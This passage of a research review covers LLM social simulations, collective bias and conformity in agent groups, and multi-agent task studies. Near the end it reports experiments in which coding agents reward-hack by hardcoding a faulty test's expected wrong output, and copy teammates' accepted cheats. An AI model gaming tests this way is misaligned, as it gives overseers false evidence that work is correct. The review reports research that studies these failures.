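For minimal control, the auditors used the same six LLMs to check whether the instructions contained unnecessary steering, and the answer was yes in 50.6 per cent of cases. This figure is less reliable because the results varied widely between LLMs, with steering identified in 72 per cent of the studies by one and 27 per cent by another.

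The auditors also compared the LLMs' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The six LLMs scored between 0.24 and 0.61, averaging 0.49. They tended to count descriptions of an agent's personality as steering, whereas the human judges regarded such descriptions as a legitimate way to make agents differ. The true share of steered studies could therefore be well below half.

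### Five experiments run again

An LLM that can name an experiment when asked may not act on that knowledge, and a steering instruction may have little effect. The auditors repeated five published experiments, first as designed and then with these flaws removed, to find out how much the flaws matter. They chose experiments that had complete code and broke at least one of the two principles on steering and awareness, so the five are not a fair sample of the field.

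The first was about fake news. Thirty agents talked to one another for 20 rounds after two of them had received a false story. The agents were originally instructed to favour information that fits their beliefs, as people tend to do. An average of 56.1 per cent of agents believed the story at the end with this instruction, compared with 32.8 per cent without it. The auditors say that the convergence "largely collapsed", but about a third of the agents still believed the story. Disbelief was strongest for false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, which agents rejected using simple geography.

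The second experiment tested balance theory, which holds that relationships among three people settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original experiment, each agent received a list of who liked whom and chose its own attitudes. The groups ended in a balanced state 60.7 per cent of the time, and agents often cited balance theory in their reasoning. When the auditors gave the agents personalities and made them work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced states fell to 34.4 per cent. An agent with two friends who disliked each other usually noticed the tension but stayed friends with both.

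In the third, 15 agents passed a message down a line, as in the game of telephone. The original researchers had told the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The auditors found no significant difference between these chains and ones whose agents they told to be as inaccurate as possible, but that doesn't show the two were alike.

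The fourth was a test of herding with 2,152 multiple-choice questions. In the original, the prompt stated how many other agents had chosen each answer. The auditors replaced these totals with a conversation in which peers argued for a particular answer. The odds of agents switching answers were about one and a half times as high in the original as with the conversation. But the conversation is not obviously the better test, because visitors to the music market that Salganik and colleagues created saw this kind of total, and so do shoppers who look at a list of bestsellers.

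The result of the fifth experiment held up. In the original, newcomers to a growing social network each chose up to three friends after seeing how many friends everyone already had, and a few agents became far more popular than the rest. In the auditors' version, which had 300 agents, each newcomer instead talked with every existing member and summed up each one in a sentence. A few agents again became very popular. In both versions, the distribution of friend counts had a long tail that fitted a power law, with exponents of 1.90 and 2.13, too close for the data to distinguish. This supports at least one part of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, because it suggests that unequal popularity can arise among LLM agents even if nobody sees a popularity count.

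According to the audit's abstract, reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse", which is a stronger claim than most of these numbers support. Belief in fake news, balance and herding all declined, but none disappeared. The first four reproductions also used LLMs from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### The same persona in bullet points

A study may satisfy all six principles and still depend on details its designers never thought about. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

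The agents' persona was a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. When the persona was written in plain prose, two agents run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time. When it was written as a list of bullet points, they cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time, and their average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round. Someone who tested only the prose version would conclude that strategic agents work well together, and would miss what looks like collective harm in the bullet-point version.

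The two texts differ in wording as well as layout. In the prose version, staying competitive appears in a subordinate clause at the end, while in the list it is part of a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". This may explain some of the drop, but researchers who write personas routinely make changes of this size without testing them.

Ye and colleagues also wanted to know whether interaction between agents enlarges such effects. They had each LLM play against four fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Against these, the switch from prose to bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, so playing another LLM agent added 48.1. A likely reason is that each defection gives the other agent grounds to defect too. Other LLMs gave different results:

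| LLM | Largest change in cooperation between two persona formats, in points | Points added by playing another LLM agent, prose against bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | −8.8 |

With DeepSeek, interaction made the effect smaller. A researcher who tested only that LLM would have found the simulation fairly robust.

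The second test was a simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or do nothing for 15 rounds. With GPT-5.2, changing the personas from bullet points to prose left the kind of action an agent took the same in 99.7 per cent of cases, but the agents directed their reposts and replies at the same target only 55.1 per cent of the time. With prose personas, they addressed the other side about 5 percentage points more often, and the network became less divided. The effect on division was much smaller with Gemini and not statistically significant with the other two LLMs. The apparent strength of an echo chamber in a simulation can therefore depend partly on how the modeller formatted the personas.

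Rule-based models are also sensitive to their details, as Boke and colleagues showed with variants of Schelling's model. But unlike bullet points in a prompt, details such as how agents search for a home correspond to something real people do, which researchers can study.

Ye and colleagues build this difference into their proposed audit. Researchers should state their claim, list the design choices that might affect it, vary those choices and report what changes. If a result changes with a realistic condition, such as how many like-minded contacts people start with, the claim holds only under some conditions, but if it changes with the formatting, the result may come from the prompt. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same team argues that the checks should become stricter as claims become stronger. Results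 used only to suggest a hypothesis should at least hold up with more than one prompt, random start and LLM, and those used to recommend a policy need the most thorough audit.

### The average persona

An LLM learns to predict likely text, so its answers tend to be typical. Wu and colleagues call the result an "average persona". A simulated population may have roughly the right average but too little variety around it, and assigning diverse personas to the agents does not guarantee diverse behaviour.

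In one game, players choose a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. Most human choices cluster around a few values, including 33, 50 and 66. GPT-4 reproduced these peaks but chose other numbers far less often than people did.

This is a serious problem for the models in this field, because their results often depend on the spread of preferences. In Granovetter's crowd, a slightly smaller spread of thresholds was enough to stop a riot from growing, even though the average stayed the same. A simulation whose LLM agents matched the average but were slightly too alike would predict no riot where a real crowd would riot. In Hatna and Benenson's model, mixed areas exist only because some residents are much more tolerant than others.

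Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies and found that 14 compared their results with human behaviour. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those found less variation than among people. Of the nine studies whose questions depended most on variation, only four checked both the average and the variation.

LLM agents may also follow others more readily than people do. Larooij and Törnberg discuss a simulation of Reddit in which an early like or dislike influenced later agents more than it influences human users. In laboratory experiments, people tend to trust their own signals too much, which helps groups escape wrong cascades. A simulation with more compliant agents would exaggerate how often crowds get stuck on a mistake.

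Studies also disagree about how LLMs behave on average. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which LLMs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma forgave opponents who defected up to 30 per cent of the time, and another in which LLMs never cooperated again after a single defection. Differences in the LLM, the game or the prompt might explain this.

### What counts as validation

Weak testing of simulations predates LLMs. The census studies by Easterly and by Card and colleagues came more than thirty years after Schelling's model, and Larooij and Törnberg note that rule-based simulations lost favour in the 2010s partly because few had a clear connection to evidence. They reviewed 35 papers to see whether LLMs had changed this. In 15, the only validation was subjective, usually someone's judgement that the agents' behaviour was believable or resembled a known social pattern. In some of these, an LLM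 made the judgement. Most of the papers relied on a single run, although the same prompt can produce different answers.

Even when researchers compared their simulations with real data, they often tested the wrong thing. Those who simulated social media checked whether the agents' posts were worded like human posts. But for testing a new way of ranking posts, it matters more whether agents react to posts when people would.

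According to Larooij and Törnberg, modellers have traditionally justified a simulation either by fitting it closely to data or by making it so simple that anyone can see why it works, as with Schelling's board. Generative agents are hard to fit to data and too complicated for anyone to see why they work. They also don't solve equifinality, the problem that several simple rules could explain the same pattern, because they add another possible cause that nobody can write down.

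Larooij and Törnberg judged that none of the studies they reviewed had done the sensitivity analysis it needed. Wu and colleagues found a little more rigour in their review of 21 studies, of which 20 tested at least some changes in the design, though nine varied only one aspect of it. The two reviews covered different papers and applied different standards.

Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that better agents would not be enough. People's behaviour also depends on what they can see, what their institutions allow and who acts first. If a simulation leaves these out or settles them arbitrarily, its designers may mistake an effect of the order of turns for an effect of the agents' social behaviour.

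### The case for simulated people

Defenders of the method accept many of these criticisms but see them as problems to solve. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that simulations could avoid much of the cost and difficulty of research with human subjects if researchers deal with bias and the lack of diversity. They considered the method already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

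A recent test gives them some support. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 agents reacted to real posts from Twitter. The researchers, some of them from Meta, tried three ways of getting the agents to engage with verified news: adding more of it, moving it higher in the feed, and attaching celebrities' names to it. All three worked, and moving news higher worked best.

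For the first method, the researchers could compare the agents with people in a similar experiment. The effects were in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is better evidence than a judgement that the agents seem believable, because it tests the response to a change, which is what a platform would want to know. But the researchers made this comparison for only one of the three methods, so it does not confirm that moving news higher would also work best with people.

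Generative agents can also represent things that simple rules cannot, including the identity and symbolism that Slee found missing from cascade models. Because they use language, they can argue about what a protest means, name a movement and react to that name. Larooij and Törnberg have doubts about the method, but they see this ability as the best reason to pursue it.

How much validation a simulation needs depends on its use. Taillandier and colleagues consider generative agents valuable in games and training exercises, where characters only need to be plausible. They accept them for generating hypotheses if the pattern persists when the wording, random start or LLM changes. To explain a social process, they would confine the LLM to a limited part of a model whose other rules are explicit, much as Blando and colleagues did, and would still require tests at every level. They do not think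 the method can support precise forecasts, such as the result of an election. They also warn that a rigorous simulated environment can make unvalidated agents seem credible.

All these standards apply to simulations meant to tell us about people. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how groups of AI systems themselves behave, since those agents do not need to resemble people. Sensitivity to prompt wording still matters in such studies, but as part of the behaviour being studied.

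## Conformity and bias in populations of AI agents

Researchers who study groups of AI agents in their own right usually ask whether a group makes the same choice its members would have made alone. The experiments are very simple, mostly a choice between two words, so researchers can trace how the group reached its choice.

### The naming game

In the naming game, two players each say a word and score points if the words match. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to study how a population can agree on a word with nobody in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 LLM agents play it. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and asked each for one letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

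The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group, so an agent had a reason to match its current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group. The prompt also listed what the agent and its partners had said in the agent's last five games. This history was empty in an agent's first game.

All the agents in a group ran on the same LLM, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups settled on a single letter with every LLM, and groups of up to 200 agents did so too.

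Although the letters were interchangeable, some of the ten won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners varied between LLMs. Sometimes the agents favoured a letter from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and their groups settled on A. But agents running on Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant preference among the ten letters in their first game, and their groups still favoured certain letters. This is a collective bias, a group preference that differs from the preferences its members show when asked alone.

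### How two equal letters become unequal

To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and followed a Llama 3.1 agent through its first three games. With no history, it chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is compatible with an even choice. After one game, it nearly always repeated its letter if the letters had matched and switched if they had not. Averaged over the four possible histories, it chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, which still showed no significant bias.

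With only two letters, an agent that repeats its letter after a success and switches after a failure always says whatever its last partner said. A population that followed only this rule could never reach agreement. Whenever an agent about to say Q met one about to say M, they would swap letters, so the number of agents about to say each letter would never change. The outcome therefore depends on how agents respond to longer histories.

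A bias towards M appears in the third game. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. Agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the letters were equivalent. Averaged over the eight most likely two-game histories, the share of M was 56.3 per cent. Agents then met M more often, so their later histories contained more successful games of M, which made them still more likely to choose it.

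Each agent has this bias, although the term might suggest that it exists only in the group. Anyone who tested a single agent with these two-game histories would find the bias, which a test with an empty history would miss. A version of Llama 3.1 without the extra training to follow instructions also developed a strong bias, so this training does not explain it.

The same bias affects how easily a group gives up a letter it has settled on. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always said the other letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The number ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the LLM and on which letter the group was using. In experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent. With Llama 3.1, groups that began in agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents.

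### Whether the LLMs already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, one of which was that the simulation's code removes alternatives from an agent's list after a successful match. They argued that this makes further matches on the same word more likely and agreement trivial.

The other was that an LLM's training text includes research on such games, so the agents may be reproducing published results. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 LLMs, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most of the LLMs recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, though fewer predicted the outcome. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the experiment cannot distinguish agents that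 develop a convention from agents that repeat what players in the literature do. Their abstract describes the results as "better explained by data leakage", a stronger claim than a test of recognition can support.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the rule about successful matches as a standard part of the naming game. They also pointed out that the rule doesn't guarantee agreement, because partners keep changing and different pairs may first succeed with different words.

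To check whether training data could explain the agents' behaviour, the researchers asked several LLMs whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. The LLMs therefore recognise a two-player game, for which the textbook advice is to stay with the first word that works. If all the agents followed that advice, pairs that had started with different words would never come to agree. Knowledge of the literature also could not explain why the agents prefer M to Q, or why the favourite differs between LLMs.

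The reply is convincing about the bias but less so about the agreement. The agents' habit of repeating a success and following recent partners could well come from training text, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. This matters more for learning about human conventions than for predicting how AI agents will behave, because any agents that companies deploy will have been trained on the same literature. On the first objection, a later study by much the same team also found the bias in a game where an agent's memory loses only its oldest entry.

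### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

That study is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026). They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that have social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", and used four LLMs: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen model QwQ-32B. They ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times with groups of 24 agents.

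Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. These examples are from groups running on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1:

| Word pair | An agent's first choice | What the groups favoured |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | leaned towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
| White, African | about even | "African" |
| straight, gay | leaned towards "straight" | "gay" |

Older versions of the naming game, in which agents follow a simple rule and have a fixed bias, produce only the first effect. The other two effects require agents whose bias changes with experience, as the Llama agent's did in its third game.

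The direction of a group's bias was hard to predict from its agents' individual tendencies. For "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical tendencies across LLMs, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". GPT-4o groups were only mildly biased at this size, whereas Llama groups chose the same word of each pair almost every time.

Flint and colleagues call all of this collective misalignment, meaning that the group's choice departs from what its members prefer individually. They explicitly do not mean a departure from human values. It is also not a collective harm by the agents' own scores, because either word earns every agent the same points. An observer might object, by an outside standard, to a group that always settles on "his", but they make no claim about which outcomes are desirable.

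### Why larger groups become predictable

Flint and colleagues wanted to study groups of thousands of agents, but having an LLM write every answer would have taken a great deal of computation. Each agent chooses between two words and remembers at most five games, so it can have only 1,365 different histories: one that is empty, four that are one game long, 16 that are two games long, and so on up to 1,024 that are five games long. They made a table of the probability that the LLM would say each word after each history. For the large groups, the simulation drew every agent's choice from this table instead of running the LLM.

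The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports a test of this shortcut. For 64 histories, the researchers compared the recorded probabilities with 1,000 answers written by Phi-4. Four differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, and about three would be expected to by chance. The results also agreed closely in the three cases where the researchers compared whole groups.

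Collective bias grew with the size of the group until the outcome was certain. These are the results for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African", between which a single agent was neutral:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, the first few games largely decide the outcome, and they depend on luck. In a group of 1,000, hundreds of pairs play before any word can take over, so lucky starts cancel out and the agents' slight tilt carries the whole group the same way each time. (An information cascade stays unpredictable however many people join, because everyone acts on the same few early choices.)

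The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", but Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Which word won could also depend on group size. Llama groups needed at least six agents to reverse their members' preference for "straight". Large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", could keep using both words without settling on one.

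The effect of group size persisted when agents gave short reasons for their choices, although *The PIMMUR Principles* found that LLM agents conformed less to the majority when they encountered it in conversation. Flint and colleagues tested the version with reasons only in smaller groups and have not established whether reversals occur in it.

They also worked out equations for an infinitely large group. In most cases, agreement on the favoured word is stable, meaning the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Agreement on the other word is often stable too. A large group whose members begin with empty histories does not reach it, but might from a different starting point.

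### Agents who see everyone's opinion

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested different starting points. Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At every step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other 49 agents and their current opinions, and tells it to reply with only the opinion it wants to support. Agents have no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt neither asks them to agree nor rewards them for agreeing.

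Let *m* be the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second. It is 1 if everyone supports the first, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The number *β* is the majority force, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If it is 0, they choose at random. The number *h* is the agents' bias, positive if they lean towards the first opinion. An agent with *h* = 0.2 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would respond to a majority of 60 to 40. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside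 field.

Suppose that *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. The formula gives these chances that the next agent will choose the opinion it leans towards:

| Agents who now support the favoured opinion | Chance that the next agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% |
| 70% | 91.7% |

Support for the favoured opinion grows when an agent's chance of picking it is higher than the share of agents who already support it, and shrinks when the chance is lower. An agent facing an even split picks the favoured opinion 69 per cent of the time, so a group that starts evenly split ends with about 99 per cent support. In a group that starts with 10 per cent support, support falls to about 6 per cent, and the other 94 per cent of agents support the opinion they lean against. The tipping point between the two outcomes is 28.5 per cent initial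 support.

The trapped state is metastable, so the group could in principle escape it by chance. But in a group of 50, the number of supporters would have to rise from about 3 to about 15 while the majority's influence kept reducing it.

### When a group can get trapped

An agent's average choice, counting the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1, is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, or tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. The group is steady when this equals the present value of *m*:

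*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]

As in Granovetter's crowd, the solutions are the points where a curve crosses the 45-degree line. The example has three, at about −0.87 (the trapped state), −0.43 (the tipping point) and 0.98. As *h* increases, the curve shifts, and the trapped state and tipping point move towards each other until they meet. For any larger *h*, there is no trapped state.

Where they meet, the curve touches the line without crossing it, so its slope is 1. The slope of tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] is *β*(1 − tanh²[*β*(*m* + *h*)]), which equals *β*(1 − *m*²) at a steady point. Setting this to 1 gives *m* = −*s*, where

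*s* = √(1 − 1/*β*)

Putting −*s* into the equation for a steady group gives −*s* = tanh[*β*(*h* − *s*)]. Solving for *h* gives the boundary

*h*_c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/*β*

where artanh undoes tanh. A group can get trapped if *β* is above 1 and its bias, in either direction, is smaller than *h*_c. For *β* = 2, *s* is 0.707 and *h*_c is 0.266, so a bias of 0.2 is too weak to protect the group. Here is the boundary for other values:

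| Majority force *β* | Boundary *h*_c | Chance, at an even split, that an agent with this bias chooses the favoured opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.138 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.266 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.434 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.537 | 99% |

If agents follow the majority strongly enough, a group can get stuck on the less favoured opinion, even if its members almost always choose the favoured one when the group is evenly split.

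Like the probabilities in Flint and colleagues' table, *β* and *h* come from the answers of single agents. Testing agents one at a time can therefore reveal that a group is at risk, as long as each agent sees what other agents have chosen.

### Nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues estimated *β* and *h* for nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell inside the boundary for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small version of Gemini 2.5, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Smaller LLMs such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer pairs at risk because they followed the majority less.

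The boundary also predicted what groups did. For each LLM, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs of opinions and started ten groups with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion they disfavoured. Groups inside the boundary tended to keep that opinion, and those outside it switched to the one they favoured.

In Gemma groups, the starting majority could change the outcome for one pair of opinions, "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups always moved towards gender self-identification, but when nine-tenths of the agents started with biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed with it. The effect was absent for "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", where Gemma groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point. Llama 3.1 8B groups showed no effect on the gender pair either, so the effect depends on both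 the topic and the LLM.

A group can also stay trapped after the pressure that trapped it has ended. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, waited for the others to respond, and then removed the stubborn agents. The Gemma group kept the opinion the stubborn agents had introduced on the gender pair, but returned to its earlier opinion on a similar pair about energy. Keeping the new opinion after the pressure ends is an example of hysteresis. It occurs even though no agent remembers anything, because each agent responds to a list of current opinions that the earlier pressure has changed. Segregation may persist in a similar way after the laws that helped create it are gone.

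De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state collective misalignment, meaning that the group supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. This differs from the reversals in the naming game, which happened without any initial majority. They also argue that such a group would systematically deviate from human values. The experiments do not show this, because the pairs include pizza and pasta, and many of the others are political questions on which people disagree. The study does show that a majority can override an LLM's leaning, which would be harmful if the leaning was good.

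### Following a majority that is wrong

None of these opinions is objectively correct, and agents might resist a majority that is plainly wrong. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested this in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* with a version of a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. They showed a simple picture to LLMs that can interpret images and asked, for example, which of two lines was as long as a third. The LLMs were almost always right when asked alone. The researchers then added wrong answers to the prompt, supposedly from other participants, and the LLMs made more errors as the number of wrong answers rose to ten. Some LLMs gave the wrong answer nearly every time, whereas people's error rate in such experiments levels off at 30 to 40 per cent.

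Conformity fell markedly when the other participants disagreed and one in five of their answers was correct, and it almost disappeared when half were correct. It rose when the pictures were harder, so even larger LLMs, which found the easy pictures easier, followed the group when a task was near the limit of their ability. The LLMs also conformed more when the prompt described the other participants as scientists or judges, and less when it described them as children or chatbots.

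### What the agents are told

The opinion experiment creates nearly ideal conditions for conformity. The prompt contains two labels, a list of who supports which, and almost nothing else to base an answer on. An agent cannot ask for reasons or look anything up, and it doesn't see its own previous opinion, so it cannot choose to keep it. De Marzo and colleagues also turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, in the LLMs that offer it.

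The list provides no evidence either, at least at the start, because the program assigned the opinions. Unlike people in an information cascade, these agents copied choices that were not based on private signals, though the prompt did not tell them this.

Adding memory might not help. An agent that remembered its own position might defend it, which would make a group harder to shift but also harder to bring back once it had shifted. In the naming game, the bias arose because agents had memories and responded to them unevenly.

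De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt with three LLMs and three pairs of opinions. The S-shaped curve appeared every time, so the tendency to follow the majority does not depend on one wording. But *β* and *h* changed enough that a pair could be at risk under one prompt and safe under another. The shares of 60 and 30 per cent therefore apply only to one prompt and one selection of topics, and are not estimates of how often deployed agents would get trapped.

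Every group in these studies also consisted of copies of a single LLM, and any agent could meet or see any other. Mixing LLMs might break up a false majority, but De Marzo and colleagues found that most of the nine LLMs leaned the same way on most topics, so a mixed group could have similar biases. In a network where agents see only a few others, small groups might continue to disagree with the majority.

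The effect of group size on conformity is less settled. An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), tested agents with meaningless labels, for which they had almost no bias. For most LLMs, the majority force *β* weakened as the group grew, but larger groups need a stronger force to reach full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other label with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents will usually contain a dissenter unless *β* is above roughly ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Llama 3 70B groups stopped reaching agreement at about 30 agents and GPT-4o groups at about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo cautioned on the news site ScienceAlert that this does not show that agents can work together on complex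 tasks.

The 2026 study found the opposite trend in three LLMs. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed the same or increased slightly, while bias tended to fall, so larger groups would be somewhat easier to trap. The LLMs were mostly newer, and the prompt called the others "AI agents" instead of "friends", so either change could explain the difference. Both studies found that more capable LLMs tend to follow the majority more closely, although when models were compared within the same family, the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

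## Groups of AI agents given tasks and shared resources

In the experiments on words and opinions, the answer a group settled on mattered little. But companies mostly want AI agents to do work, such as writing software or booking appointments, where mistakes can hurt someone. Several studies in 2026 therefore compared groups of agents doing such work with a single agent doing the whole job alone.

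### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with a file of tests. One test in each file expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer. This is an example of reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

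Vaid ran 17 experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. The first 14 used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted every successful cheat. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

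Everyone on a team worked on the same problem, so a team with a cheat in its record may have had a problem that was easier to cheat on. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in some records and not in others. One planted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

The 44 per cent is much higher than the 7 per cent for lone agents because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated even though they had no teammates to copy. A good part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent therefore came from telling agents that the check was lax, and the rest came from a teammate's example.

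Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent of agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid proposes that the "accepted" label may act as permission, and that the cheat also shows agents a method that works when every honest solution fails. Agents copied even rejected cheats, which suggests that seeing the method has an effect even without permission.

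### Whether cheating has a threshold

To find out how many examples agents needed before they cheated, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most agents cheated after seeing at most one example of cheating. If GPT-4.1 agents each have a 9 per cent chance of cheating unprompted, a team of 4 has a 31 per cent chance of at least one cheat in the first round, and a team of 16 has a 78 per cent chance. Once a cheat is in the record, nearly all the other agents cheat too. A test of single agents that found a rate of 9 per cent would therefore give little idea of what a team would do.

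These agents are copies of one model, so they all have the same threshold, unlike the people in Granovetter's crowd. Each has an 86 per cent chance of cheating after one example. The first to cheat is a copy that happens to do so unprompted, much like the spontaneous instigators in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

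Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents when links were random and 26 per cent when an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another. In Centola and colleagues' model of unpopular norms, random links stopped the spread because doubters needed pressure from several neighbours. The experiment's result fits a process in which one contact is enough to spread the behaviour, as with Watts's vulnerable agents, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference between the two kinds of network.

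About 21 agents per network cheated, or 11 per cent, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it cannot have influenced all of them directly. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that seeing teammates fail also led agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14 per cent cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. The spread therefore resembles a cascade among agents with a threshold of one, but only on some problems. The experiment could not locate a tipping point, because every network started with one planted cheater.

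Honest agents could stop much of the cheating if they spoke up early. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

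### Teams that leave safety to someone else

Agents can also do harm as a group even when each does its own part properly. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams with assigned roles. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on conduct that American regulators had penalised, and two were software projects. In every task, a good result for the business conflicted with ethical conduct. An LLM scored ethics in the consulting jobs using standards adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave.

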